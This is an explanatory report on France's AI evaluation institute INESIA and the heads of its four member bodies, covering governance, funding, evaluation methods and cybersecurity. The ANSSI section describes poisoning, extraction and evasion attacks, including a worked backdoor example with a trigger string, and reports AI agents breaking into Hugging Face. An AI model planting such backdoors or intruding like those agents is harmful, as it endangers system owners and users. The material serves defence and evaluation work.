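# The heads of ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN, the four bodies behind France's AI evaluation institute INESIA

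## How INESIA joins four public bodies, and who directs it

INESIA, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle, is France's national institute for evaluating artificial intelligence (AI) and making it secure. The government announced it on 31 January 2025, a few days before an international AI summit in Paris. AI evaluation means testing a model or system by a stated method to measure its performance, reliability or risks. INESIA is a standing arrangement between four existing public bodies and has no legal personality. Two government departments jointly direct it.

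ANSSI, headed by Vincent Strubel, is the national cybersecurity agency. Inria, headed by Bruno Sportisse, is the national research institute for digital science and technology. LNE, the Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais, is the national laboratory for measurement and testing. PEReN, the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique, is a state team of technical experts that helps regulators examine digital platforms and their algorithms.

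Two departments direct INESIA. The SGDSN, the general secretariat for defence and national security, serves the prime minister. The DGE (Direction générale des Entreprises) is the economy ministry's directorate for business.

### The proposal and the announcement

The Paris think tank Institut Montaigne had argued for something similar in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*. It pointed out that Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, and concluded that France was behind. It wanted a French AI authority to rigorously assess the capabilities and risks of the most advanced systems and help AI companies manage those risks. Because an authority takes time to create, it proposed starting with an evaluation centre, to open as early as 2024, that would bring together those already working in the field. Institut Montaigne thought this centre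 could be a forerunner of the authority.

INESIA looks much like that centre, about a year late, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the government took the idea from the think tank. The government has not built the second stage. INESIA is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order a model off the market. Under the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, those powers belong to the European Commission and national regulators.

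Clara Chappaz, then minister for AI and the digital economy, announced INESIA. LNE (2025), a member of the institute, dates the official inauguration to 31 January. The trade site ActuIA puts it in February, and Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) links the news to the opening of the summit week, which ran from 6 to 11 February. The government used the summit to promote the new institute, which probably explains the different dates.

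The government promoted INESIA mostly as a source of public confidence. InDiplomacy reported Chappaz as saying that the institute would "help us to understand intelligence models to build trust". The Comité interministériel de l'intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) mentions INESIA just after the "cafés IA", public discussions planned for towns across the country, and calls it a first in Europe. That is true only of the European Union, because the British institute was more than a year older.

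LNE describes the purpose a little differently, putting national security first and public trust second. These aims can conflict. Publishing results builds trust, but a security service that finds a serious weakness in a widely used model has good reasons to keep it secret, at least for a while.

### What the missing legal personality means

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire people, sign contracts, own equipment, sue or be sued in its own name. A member body or a ministry employs the engineers and researchers who do its work, and Inria, LNE or the State must sign any contract with an AI company for access to a model.

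Inria and LNE are public establishments, legal persons with their own boards and budgets, while ANSSI and PEReN are services of the State. ANSSI's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) describes the agency as a service of the prime minister, dating from 2009, under the SGDSN's authority. PEReN depends on the DGE for its administration and budget. The SGDSN and the DGE, which direct INESIA, therefore each have one of the four members attached to them. They have to rely more on agreement or funding to work with Inria and LNE.

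LNE mentions financial support from France 2030, the state's large investment programme. Otherwise, each member brings its own resources, which makes it easy to overestimate what INESIA has to spend. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported in October 2026 that Inria was launching a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems. INESIA works on the same subject, but the programme is Inria's, so the sum does not indicate the size of INESIA's budget.

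The government gave the institute three missions: to analyse systemic risks that bear on national security, to support the application of AI regulation, and to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models. For the second, regulators need technical tests to know whether a system meets the rules. The members' specialities match these missions only loosely. PEReN already works for regulators and LNE already tests systems, but a question such as whether a model resists attack could reasonably go to ANSSI, Inria or LNE, so somebody has to divide up the work.

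### The SGDSN and the DGE

The two directing departments handle that task. Nicolas Roche has headed the SGDSN since 2025, when he succeeded Stéphane Bouillon. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 16* (2025), the record of a defence committee hearing, Roche previously ran the office of Jean-Yves Le Drian at the foreign ministry and was ambassador to Iran from 2022 to 2025.

At the same hearing, Roche explained how the SGDSN had handled the 2025 update of the national strategic review, France's main statement of defence and security policy. Its task was to coordinate the work of others, not to write the whole text. It could not implement the review alone either, and Roche promised to hold as many meetings as it took for each ministry to remember its commitments. The example concerns defence planning, not INESIA, but it fairly illustrates what an interministerial secretariat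 can do with bodies it does not command.

Roche mentioned INESIA before the same committee on 25 March 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 40* (2026), he listed the institute's first roadmap among the strategic documents that the SGDSN had coordinated, along with the strategic review and the national strategies for space and cybersecurity. He told the deputies that the main concern now was to put all of these into practice.

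The subject that day was foreign manipulation of information. He said deepfakes were not so difficult to detect, and he was more worried about the manipulation of AI models themselves. An analyst can examine a single fake video, but a model that someone has tampered with could give slanted answers to everyone who uses it, and detecting the tampering requires systematic testing. This concern helps to explain why a defence secretariat wants a role in evaluating AI.

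The hearing also covered Viginum, the French service that detects foreign digital interference, which is under Roche's authority too. Viginum has its own founding decree, which the government revised in February 2026 after opinions from the data protection authority (CNIL) and the Conseil d'État, the state's legal adviser. It may work only from open sources, and an ethics and scientific committee oversees it. Outsiders can read what Viginum may do and who checks it. INESIA is more loosely organised, and each member keeps its own head and rules.

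The DGE, which Thomas Courbe headed when INESIA began, promotes the competitiveness of French companies, including AI developers, and has a large part in preparing France for the AI Act. This work gives it useful contacts with the firms whose models INESIA may want to test. It also puts the DGE in an awkward position, because it wants French AI companies to succeed but helps to direct a body that could publish unflattering results about them. The SGDSN's presence partly offsets this.

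The two departments were already used to working on the same issues. Chappaz told the Assemblée nationale's defence committee that the SGDSN, ANSSI and the DGE were all contributing to the thinking on cyber and AI threats for the strategic review. It is unclear whether INESIA also has its own director or secretary-general, or a formal steering committee.

### What the members have produced together

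The four bodies were cooperating before INESIA was created. Inria and LNE signed an agreement in 2024. All four bodies contributed to *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of the cyber risks of AI led by ANSSI, as did CNIL and the armed forces ministry's AI agency. The co-signatories of the English version included German and Canadian cybersecurity authorities. The analysis came out in February 2025, the month of the summit, so most of the work must have predated the institute.

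INESIA represents France in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. France was a founding member, although it did not yet have an institute. The network runs joint tests, in which teams from several countries try out the same method on the same models. A first pilot took place in time for the launch, and France took part in the two exercises that followed in 2025.

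Singapore's institute led the first of these, on whether a model's safeguards hold up in languages other than English. The teams tested two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in ten languages, including French. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards. Human annotators and another language model graded the answers. The safeguards were stronger in some languages and for some harms than for others, and the automatic grades sometimes disagreed with the human ones. A national institute therefore needs people who read the language, and can't rely on a model alone to grade a translated English test.

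The other exercise tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the British institute led one on cybersecurity. The participants were less interested in ranking models than in learning how to run such tests, because an agent's score can depend heavily on the tools and the number of attempts the tester allows. Both exercises were collective, so they are little evidence of what INESIA could do alone.

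INESIA released its own first publications on Monday 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after the announcement. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presented them as France's attempt to gain influence in AI safety while it remains far behind the United States and China in creating models. The attempt makes some sense, because an evaluator does not have to build the most advanced models. But it needs access to them, and most of the companies that could grant it are foreign.

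### The case for pooling, and the case against

The obvious argument for the French arrangement is speed. A new public establishment would have needed a legal text, a budget and premises, and would have had to recruit against AI companies that pay far more. Pooling four existing bodies gave the government an institute to present at the summit and experienced people to staff it. By its own count, LNE alone had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and completed over 1,500 evaluations. The State also avoided adding another agency to a long list.

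The 22 months count against this argument, because although pooling produced an institute quickly, publications in its name came slowly. Some of the delay may be due to the difficulty of the work, which is new everywhere, and some to the structure. An LNE engineer answers to LNE's management, which has customers waiting, and PEReN's experts have regulators' requests to handle. When these compete with an INESIA project, INESIA has no staff of its own to assign instead.

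INESIA depends on the same kind of coordination between ministries that the national audit court found wanting in its report on French AI policy as a whole. Cour des comptes (2025) found that governance had remained complex, despite some improvements and several successful examples of joint work with other national strategies. The State had programmed €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it first announced, and by 30 June 2025 it had spent only 35% of the money because most schemes were slow to start. The full report, available from Vie publique, lists defence and security among the areas where the strategy's first phase made less clear progress. These findings concern the strategy in general, and INESIA, which was five months old at the date of the spending figures, can't fairly be held responsible for them.

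INESIA's main weakness is probably that it has no head or staff of its own, rather than that it lacks legal personality. The British institute, which is part of a government ministry, and Viginum also lack separate legal personality, but each has its own head and staff, so it is clear who sets priorities and who has to explain a failure. France could give INESIA a head and staff without making it a legal person. For now, a disagreement among the members would go up to the SGDSN, which answers to the prime minister, and the DGE, which answers to the economy minister. If the SGDSN and the DGE also disagreed, only the prime minister would have authority over both.

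## ANSSI: Vincent Strubel on AI and cybersecurity

Vincent Strubel has spent most of his career in the organisation he now runs. According to ANSSI's *Leadership team*, he graduated from the École polytechnique and Télécom ParisTech and in 2005 joined the DCSSI, the directorate that later became ANSSI. He managed a research laboratory, then a division, then the expertise department. In July 2020 he became head of OSIIC, a new operator for the State's classified information systems. He has been ANSSI's director-general since 4 January 2023.

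### What ANSSI can do about AI

ANSSI has the same powers over AI as over any other computer system. It gives advice, certifies products and helps the victims of attacks. It can also audit systems, but it manages only about fifty audits a year, while the State and France's 300 or so operators of vital importance, such as power companies, run thousands of systems.

Strubel gave these figures to the Assemblée nationale's defence committee on 13 May 2026. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel* (2026) also covers ANSSI's weak power to punish. For now, the agency can only ask a judge for criminal penalties. NIS 2, a European directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, would put about 20,000 French organisations under ANSSI's supervision. It would also allow faster administrative penalties, decided by an independent commission. France first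 has to write the directive into its own law. According to Clapaud's *UECC 2026* (2026), the French cybersecurity industry was still hoping in September that the Assemblée would pass the bill.

ANSSI has no offensive role and is not an intelligence service, which Strubel thinks has helped it win trust. He also insists that it doesn't change its security judgements to favour French products. He told deputies that some public bodies check that Airbus and Boeing aircraft are safe while others promote Airbus, and that there are good reasons to keep the two roles apart.

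On 30 April 2026 the prime minister announced Ariane, a new national authority for digital technology and AI. Despite its name, it mainly deals with the ministries' own computer systems. The announcement followed an attack that month on ANTS, the agency that issues identity documents. A deputy asked Strubel about a press report of serious tension between ANSSI and the prime minister. He flatly denied it and said the State would quickly settle any such tension by replacing the director-general. A serving official could hardly have answered otherwise, but his account of the reform is plausible. The State has thousands of applications built in different ways, and Ariane is supposed to reduce their number and variety. ANSSI will still set the cybersecurity requirements and check that ministries meet them.

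### How attackers can target an AI system

ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides the subject into three areas. The first, the cybersecurity of AI, means protecting AI systems, for example by stopping an outsider from making a hospital's chatbot reveal patients' records. The second, cybersecurity through AI, means using AI for defence, such as a model that looks for intruders on a network. The third, cybersecurity in the face of AI, concerns attackers who use AI, perhaps to write convincing fraudulent emails or find weaknesses in software. INESIA works mostly on the cybersecurity of AI, but most of the public argument in 2026 has been about attackers who use it.

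The joint risk analysis that ANSSI led in February 2025 covers how to protect AI systems. Because these are still computer systems, an attacker can break into the servers that host them or steal an administrator's password. The analysis also describes three kinds of attack specific to AI. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data or the model's parameters so that the model gives wrong answers, either in general or only to chosen inputs. In extraction, the attacker recovers confidential information from a trained model, such as its parameters or training data. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misreads it, without changing the model itself.

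Suppose a company trains a model to recognise malicious files, partly on examples collected from the internet. An attacker adds several hundred malicious files to that collection, puts the same unusual string of characters in each, and labels them harmless. The model learns to treat the string as a sign of safety. It still scores well in the company's tests, because none of the test files contain the string, and the company puts it into service. The attacker can then get a new malicious program past the model by inserting the string.

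The recommendations follow fairly directly from such cases. An organisation should know where its models, software libraries and data come from, which in this example would at least identify the collection as a weak point. It should match the AI system's autonomy to the risk, with a person approving important actions. It should also keep track of the connections between the system and the rest of its network, because an assistant that can read email and open files gives an attacker a way into both. ANSSI and its partners also recommended continuous monitoring and staff training. Little of this is new to a cybersecurity professional, which was partly intentional, as the analysis treats AI as something organisations can manage by adapting familiar methods.

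ANSSI held a crisis exercise on 11 February 2025, the last day of the summit week, in which AI and cybersecurity specialists dealt with a simulated attack. They have good reason to practise together because, as Strubel has said, when an AI system behaves oddly it is often impossible to tell for certain whether somebody attacked it or the model malfunctioned. A security team would look for an intruder while the developers looked at the data, and somebody would have to decide in the meantime whether to switch the system off. A much larger exercise in September 2025, REMPAR25, trained nearly 1,300 organisations, but for cyber crises in general.

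### Strubel's evidence to parliament

Strubel gave his fullest account of AI under oath on 30 April 2026, to a commission of inquiry into France's digital dependencies. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel* (2026), the record of that hearing, begins with ordinary software. Strubel said the world was losing the battle against vulnerabilities, flaws an attacker could use, because the number published each year had grown by an average of 18% annually over five years, to about 50,000.

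Strubel added that attackers exploited a third of these flaws on the day of publication. In May he said about 30% within 24 hours. Taken literally, that would mean attackers exploited some 15,000 new flaws a year almost immediately, which is hard to believe. Antoine Valentin, a deputy at the May hearing, gave a more likely figure when he said that 29% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2025 were already in use by the day of publication. That is a much smaller group of flaws than Strubel's wording suggests, but nobody can install a patch in time to stop an attack that comes on the first day.

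Strubel also complained that buyers know too little about what software contains. He said we have more information about a sausage, which we can trace back to the pig. Attackers had recently slipped malicious code into open-source components, including the widely used Axios. Even when somebody notices quickly, it is very hard to find every product that uses the compromised component. The European Cyber Resilience Act will require a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a product's components. Strubel wanted to extend the requirement to AI and said France was pursuing this in the G7.

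An SBOM for AI has to cover more than an ordinary one, because a company may build its assistant on a model that another firm adapted from a third firm's model, each time with different training data. If somebody discovers that one of the datasets was poisoned, the company needs to know whether its assistant depends on it. An SBOM doesn't show that any component is safe, but it shortens the search once someone has found a bad one. ANSSI's list of international publications it has jointly led includes an SBOM for AI, dated 13 May 2026, and a declaration by the G7 cybersecurity working group from two weeks later.

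Strubel's main worry about AI systems was that no method can yet give them security guarantees comparable to those for conventional software. Evaluation is imperfect, and nobody has mastered certification. Developers can't fix a model with a simple patch, because they have to retrain it, with uncertain results. He named this as a priority for INESIA.

He was also concerned about many people using the same models. Human programmers make different mistakes, whereas one AI model could repeat the same mistake in a huge number of programs. In May he warned that rapid, uniform adoption could create a "monoculture", with weaknesses that might only show up later. Something similar happened with ordinary software shortly before the 2024 Olympics, when a faulty update to the leading security product disabled millions of computers around the world. Strubel said France suffered relatively little, partly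 because it relied less on that product.

He told the defence committee that AI was accelerating existing trends rather than bringing a "total break". It made vulnerabilities easier to find and exploit, so he expected significantly more incidents in the coming years. This increase had not yet appeared in ANSSI's totals. The agency handled about 1,360 incidents in both 2024 and 2025, which Strubel called a high plateau. Data thefts rose by about 50%, but he attributed this partly to criminals switching from ransomware to data theft, which was easier, and 60% of the cases turned out to be bluffs.

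These totals are weak evidence about AI in either direction. They end in 2025, before the models that caused most alarm, and Strubel pointed out that they include only what reaches ANSSI. To show how badly people count attacks, he cited the Paris Olympics, where ANSSI recorded about 500 attacks and the International Olympic Committee recorded 55 billion. ANSSI counted an attack when an attacker achieved an intended effect on a target, while other methods count every message an attacker sends.

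### Mythos and the argument over a "break"

In early April, the American company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It at first gave access only to selected partners, mostly American companies, so that they could strengthen their defences. *IA et cybersécurité* (2026), a short paper from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, described reactions ranging from panic to denial. Anthropic was negotiating access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, when the deputy Patricia Lemoine asked the government what guarantees France had, in the Assemblée nationale's *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*.

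ANSSI had no access to Mythos. Strubel told the inquiry that he was relying on indirect accounts, which he treated with some caution, and that they suggested the model was more a milestone in an existing trend than a break from it. He said other developers were reaching similar levels and later models would go further. He thought Mythos could give a human attacker credible help in finding and exploiting flaws, but that people were still needed to run a complete attack, which requires understanding the victim's network and putting the steps together.

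Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, agreed that Mythos was not unique. According to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*, he told a French inquiry that Mistral's own models or Chinese ones could find the same flaws. He also advised against letting Mythos scan the army's code, because this would create a dependence that was almost impossible to reverse. Mensch sells a competing product, so he had a commercial reason to say both, though the concern about dependence is reasonable.

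Campus Cyber, which brings together French cybersecurity companies and users, examined the case at more length in *Mythos et autres modèles-frontière* (2026). It accepted that the improvement was probably real. The British AI Security Institute had tested the model and confirmed significant progress, and software makers were already correcting flaws found with AI. One American partner said that Mythos had done a year's worth of human security testing in three weeks. But Campus Cyber also saw a marketing operation, and complained that no independent European expert had checked the claims.

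Campus Cyber largely agreed with Strubel that Mythos continued an existing trend, but it described AI's effect on cybersecurity as a "complete break", more immediate than that of quantum computing. It reasoned that enough gradual improvement becomes a change in kind. If a freely available model can find flaws in thousands of systems within weeks, and nobody can fix them that fast, defences that used to work reasonably well may stop working. Experts it consulted expected open models equivalent to Mythos within six to ten months.

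This argument is stronger than Strubel's phrase implies, and his own figures support it. If organisations already can't keep up with 50,000 vulnerabilities a year, a steep increase could do disproportionate damage. Still, the two sides made similar recommendations. Campus Cyber wanted organisations to check their backups and divide up their networks, and Strubel wanted systems that could tolerate a flaw for a while. He also wanted developers to use AI while writing software so that fewer flaws reached the public, and suggested that European law might one day require an AI check before a product went on sale.

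ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026) noted that by 29 May ANSSI had not published an official position on the model. Its director had spoken to parliament, but companies had no written advice specific to Mythos. ANSSI may have been right not to judge a model it could not test. The British institute had access to the model, so it did not have to decide whether to judge it untested.

Strubel was more clearly right about dependence. In April he had warned of a "kill switch", meaning that a foreign government could use export controls to cut off a digital service. The decision to cut off access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came on 12 June, and the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Dependance Day* called it the kill switch made real. Clubic's *Chiffrement vs Police* (2026), an interview with Strubel later that month, also covers the American export restrictions on Anthropic.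 A French evaluator that depends on access to American models could lose it in the same way.

### Whether his view has moved

Strubel's public position had barely changed by October, when he spoke at the Assises, the cybersecurity industry's annual meeting in Monaco. He described AI as a force multiplier that would not make impossible attacks possible, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment les agents IA bouleversent la cybersécurité, défensive et offensive* (2026), a summary written by AI agents from a French press article. An executive at the security company Glimps later restated Strubel's observation more starkly, saying that attacks which often failed now almost always succeed, according to Le Fil IA's *Le dirigeant de Glimps juge que l'IA rend les cyberattaques quasi certaines* (2026), also written by AI. If that is even roughly true, the absence of a "total break" is not very reassuring.

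Part of what Strubel said in April is also out of date, since it is no longer safe to assume that a person has to run the whole attack. Boero (2026) wrote in *Le scénario catastrophe d'une IA qui pirate un pays entier* that the question of whether AI can carry out a cyberattack alone stopped being theoretical when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Marchive (2026) reported on 1 December in *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* that a wave of attacks using AI agents had appeared in Asia in September and was spreading, although he did not consider the situation hopeless.

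AI agents could make attacks possible for more people, though Strubel can still say that the techniques are old. A lone teenager can't carry out an intrusion that needs a team of specialists, but could if an agent did the specialists' work. This would be a new threat to a hospital that only people like that teenager would have bothered to attack.

Cryptography is a different test because AI could produce an attack that nobody knew how to make. ANSSI issued an opinion on this possibility on 4 December 2026, three days after Anthropic published four papers on lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and some lattice problems are very hard to solve in hundreds of dimensions. Much post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers, relies on that difficulty. Three American standards use lattices with extra mathematical structure, while another scheme, FrodoKEM,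 uses lattices without it.

Anthropic's attack on structured lattices needs a quantum computer and more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, whereas ANSSI put the number of electrons in the universe at 2²⁵⁶. Cryptographers call such an attack "galactic" because nobody could ever run it, and it requires far more computation than the best known attacks against the standards. ANSSI therefore saw no immediate practical effect, but thought the new approach might lead to improvements. The results on unstructured lattices strengthened confidence in FrodoKEM.

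The agency still advises combining post-quantum methods with established ones, so that an attacker has to break both, and being ready to replace either. It wants sensitive systems to make this change by the end of 2030. From 2027 it will require protection against quantum computers in the most critical products it approves, and from 2028 in the others.

The opinion also treats better AI models, along with quantum computers and academic research, as something that could weaken today's cryptography. This is hard to reconcile with the October claim about impossible attacks, because an AI model might find the mathematics needed to decipher a message that no one can read today. Strubel has not withdrawn "no total break", and nothing in the opinion shows that such a break has happened, but his agency's advice now allows for the possibility more than his speeches do.

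### The means to test AI

ANSSI has about 660 staff, fewer than some of its European counterparts, and a single serious case can occupy many of them. Its largest response took 2,500 working days, equivalent to twenty people working full-time for six months. Clapaud reported that the agency described the summer of 2026 as "horrible" for French cybersecurity.

La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported in August that ANSSI was also in heavy demand to assess AI products and had issued a tender, involving a working group named Sepia, for an outside check of its approach to future evaluations. The tender fits Strubel's admission in April that nobody has mastered AI certification. Campus Cyber expects models to reach the top scores on existing cybersecurity tests very soon, so any method will need frequent revision.

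ANSSI has dealt with a shortage of auditors before. Since 2014 it has approved private firms to carry out security audits, which allows many more than the fifty a year it can do itself. It could do the same for AI, but it would first need a method reliable enough to hand over to private firms.

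## Inria: Bruno Sportisse and the research programme on AI evaluation

Bruno Sportisse is an applied mathematician who has spent his whole scientific career with or within Inria. The President of the Republic appointed him chairman and chief executive by decree in June 2018, according to WebTimeMedias' *Inria : Bruno Sportisse nouveau Pdg*. He took over from François Sillion, who had run the institute for five months after Antoine Petit left to head the CNRS, another national research organisation. Inria's official biography, *Bruno Sportisse*, dates the appointment to 27 June but is itself undated, so it can't confirm that he was still in office in December 2026.

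Like Strubel, Sportisse graduated from the École polytechnique. He wrote his doctoral thesis on high-dimensional dynamical systems, in which many quantities change together over time, and then worked on computer simulations of the environment. In 2003 he and Isabelle Herlin founded an Inria team on data assimilation, which corrects simulations with real measurements, as in weather forecasting. According to ERCIM News' *Bruno Sportisse appointed CEO of Inria and President of ERCIM EEIG*, he also began a two-year term in October 2018 as president of ERCIM EEIG, a European grouping of research institutes.

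### The 2024 agreement with LNE

Within INESIA, Inria researches how to evaluate AI, while LNE mostly carries out tests. A testing laboratory can put a thousand questions to a model and report the score. Researchers study whether that score predicts how the model will behave in a hospital or a tax office, and whether a second laboratory would get the same result.

Inria and LNE had agreed to combine their work on AI evaluation before INESIA existed. Sportisse and Thomas Grenon of LNE signed a framework agreement on 23 May 2024, with Marina Ferrari, the secretary of state for digital affairs, present. According to LNE's *AI* (2024), they wanted to set up an "AI Evaluation" programme through a centre that would do research, experiments and checks.

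Their first objective was to research security risks and ways to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. This included research on metrics (the quantities a test measures) and protocols (the steps a tester follows). They also planned to develop new tests and give companies and public administrations the facilities to run them, starting with systems covered by the AI Act. Finally, they wanted to hold a regular international evaluation campaign that would certify how well general-purpose models perform particular tasks.

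The research has advanced furthest, since it led to the programme that Inria launched in September 2026, 28 months after the signing. The centre seems to have become INESIA, with ANSSI and PEReN as additional members. The international campaign is harder to identify. The International Network's joint tests don't fit the description, because they were meant to improve methods, not to certify models.

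A smaller project, a public leaderboard comparing models' results on tasks in French, came closer to the third objective. Fabien Le Voyer, who directs Inria's AI programme, announced it in *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), an Inria interview for the Paris summit. Inria was preparing the leaderboard with LNE, Hugging Face, the supercomputing organisation GENCI and the government's AI coordination team. One of its tests would use questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

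### Why a good score can mislead

The baccalauréat is an appealing test for language models because teachers wrote the questions in French, examiners have marking schemes, and the public knows roughly what a good mark means. But a model's training data may already include the exam, since companies train models on text from the internet, where past papers and model answers are widely available.

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 old mathematics questions correctly. To find out whether it has memorised them, researchers write 100 new questions on the same topics, and the score falls to 65. Memorisation could explain the drop, but so could harder questions. If pupils who have seen neither set do equally well on both, memorisation becomes the more likely explanation. Writing and testing new questions takes time and money, and the questions lose much of their value once somebody publishes them.

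Chance is another difficulty. If a model's true success rate is 80%, its score on 100 questions will typically fall within about 8 percentage points of that rate. A table that ranks a model with 82 above one with 79 may therefore reflect only chance. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so reducing it to 2 points means writing and checking about 1,600 questions.

Safety tests need even more attempts because the failures that matter may be rare. If a model refuses a dangerous request in all of 1,000 random trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. At a million such requests a day, that would allow up to about 3,000 failures. This estimate also holds only if real requests resemble the test requests. An attacker will look for the unusual wording that works, as in the example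 of the poisoned file detector, so the result may not predict much about how the model handles a deliberate attack.

An average can also hide a serious fault in one area. Karteek Alahari, Inria's deputy scientific director for AI, pointed out in the same interview that the Chinese model DeepSeek seemed fast and economical but erased information users requested about the Tiananmen Square protests. Such a model could get excellent marks in mathematics and most of history. Evaluators would notice the problem only if they asked about that subject, and they would then have to decide how heavily to weigh it against the other results.

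Alahari complained that research teams around the world were working on evaluation "without an organized movement", although new models came out every month. Without evaluation, he said, researchers could not explain to companies or the public how to use a model, or whether to use it at all. That is a good argument for a national programme, but the pace he described also makes such a programme difficult, because a method that takes three years to develop has to work on models that did not exist when the research began.

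### The €13.5 million programme

The money comes from France 2030, which has a total budget of €54 billion. In November 2025, the French government's *France 2030 : 300 M€ investis dans 15 programmes de recherche stratégiques* (2025) listed "Évaluation de l'IA" as one of 15 new research programmes sharing €300 million. The programme's stated aim was to establish a national "ecosystem" for the evaluation and cybersecurity of AI. Inria announced the launch on 22 September 2026.

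Inria runs the programme as the State's programme agency for digital technology, a role separate from managing its own laboratories. A programme agency plans national research in its field and brings in universities and other institutes, so Inria should not keep all of the €13.5 million for its own teams. Le Voyer said many researchers from other institutions had already helped to design the programme.

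Sophie Proust was the agency's executive director in 2025, according to Inria's *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025). Le Voyer was in charge of AI and Ludovic Mé of cybersecurity, and the evaluation programme falls within both fields. LaLIST's short notice of the launch does not specify the programme's scientific leader, partners, duration or planned tests. Inria's earlier promises are therefore the best guide to its content.

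Le Voyer said in 2025 that INESIA would differ from other countries' AI safety institutes by working within the AI Act and covering more than security and the most advanced models. It would provide metrics and test protocols for everything in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. These requirements include reliability, robustness, cybersecurity and transparency.

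There is a good case for this choice, because a biased recruitment program can harm people now, whether or not it uses the latest language model, and regulators will need a defensible way to examine it. But the subjects have little in common technically. Researchers might test a recruitment program for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the candidate's sex and comparing the results. That would teach them almost nothing about whether a general-purpose model can help someone break into a computer network.

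€13.5 million is not much for such a range. The 15 programmes received €20 million each on average, and in June 2026 Inria and the State launched another programme, on the environmental effects of digital technology, with €25 million, according to the French government's *France 2030 : lancement d'un programme de recherche pour un numérique écoresponsable* (2026). If a researcher costs roughly €100,000 a year, €13.5 million would pay for 27 people for five years, with nothing left for computing. The France 2030 research programme on AI, which Inria already leads with the CNRS and the atomic energy commission (CEA), will help because it funds projects on trustworthy AI and its mathematical foundations. Even so, Inria will probably have to choose between supporting the AI Act and studying the most advanced models, or do one of them superficially.

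Bruno Bonnell, who runs France 2030, wanted companies to invest alongside the state in all 15 programmes. This is ordinary industrial policy for batteries or medicines, but it is riskier for evaluation, because the companies most interested in paying may be those whose models the researchers will test. They could reasonably contribute computing time or access to models, provided they had no say over the methods or the publication of results.

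### Sovereignty and neutrality

Sportisse has said little in public about the risks of AI, certainly much less than Strubel. His clearest contribution to AI evaluation is the agreement he signed with LNE. Le Voyer and Alahari made the more detailed arguments, presumably with the institute's approval, but it would be wrong to treat their views as his.

Le Voyer also raised digital sovereignty, broadly a country's ability to make its own technology choices without depending too much on foreign suppliers. He said Inria's AI programme would turn software libraries for cleaning and preparing data into a "sovereign digital commons for AI". When the government announced the evaluation programme, it likewise listed the subject under "sovereign technologies", alongside a project to design AI chips that would reduce dependence on the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

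In March 2024 the Hceres, the national body that assesses public research and higher education, published an evaluation of Inria. The editorial in Inria's 2024 annual report lists this among the year's milestones. The evaluation came out two months before the agreement with LNE, so it can't be used to judge the AI evaluation programme. Le Voyer described opening Inria to the humanities and social sciences as one of the priorities of its performance contract with the State. This has some bearing on AI evaluation, because judging whether a chatbot's account of a protest is fair, or how an AI system affects people's jobs, takes more than computer science.

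Alahari called Inria "a neutral actor" that had to build trust and work with everyone. This is partly fair, since Inria is a public institute and does not depend on selling a chatbot. But it also has a role in industrial policy. It created the company Probabl to develop scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and worked with GENCI on a French bid for European funding to give companies and researchers easier access to supercomputers. Strubel's argument for keeping aircraft safety checks separate from the promotion of Airbus also applies to Inria, because it helps both to check the safety of AI and to promote it.

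This doesn't make Inria's research unreliable. If Inria publishes a method, with the questions and the code, an American or Chinese developer can repeat the test and object to anything that favours a French model. But publication also ruins many tests, because developers can train their next models on the questions. Keeping the questions secret protects the test, but outsiders then have to trust that the examiner is neutral. Inria could publish its methods while a different body kept the questions and ran the tests. LNE, which already tests products as its business, would be the obvious candidate.

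## LNE and PEReN: the heads of the testing laboratory and the platform-analysis team

LNE has nearly 1,000 staff and about 5,000 customers, and has tested other people's products for 125 years. In 2025 its engineers tested an underwater glider and calibrated instruments that measure the voltage in X-ray machines. Thomas Grenon, its director-general, was already in charge in 2021, according to Contrôles Essais Mesures' *Signature du contrat d'objectifs et de performance entre le LNE et l'État*. He signed LNE's 2026 anniversary statement, *125 years of expertise*, but that doesn't show whether he was still there in December.

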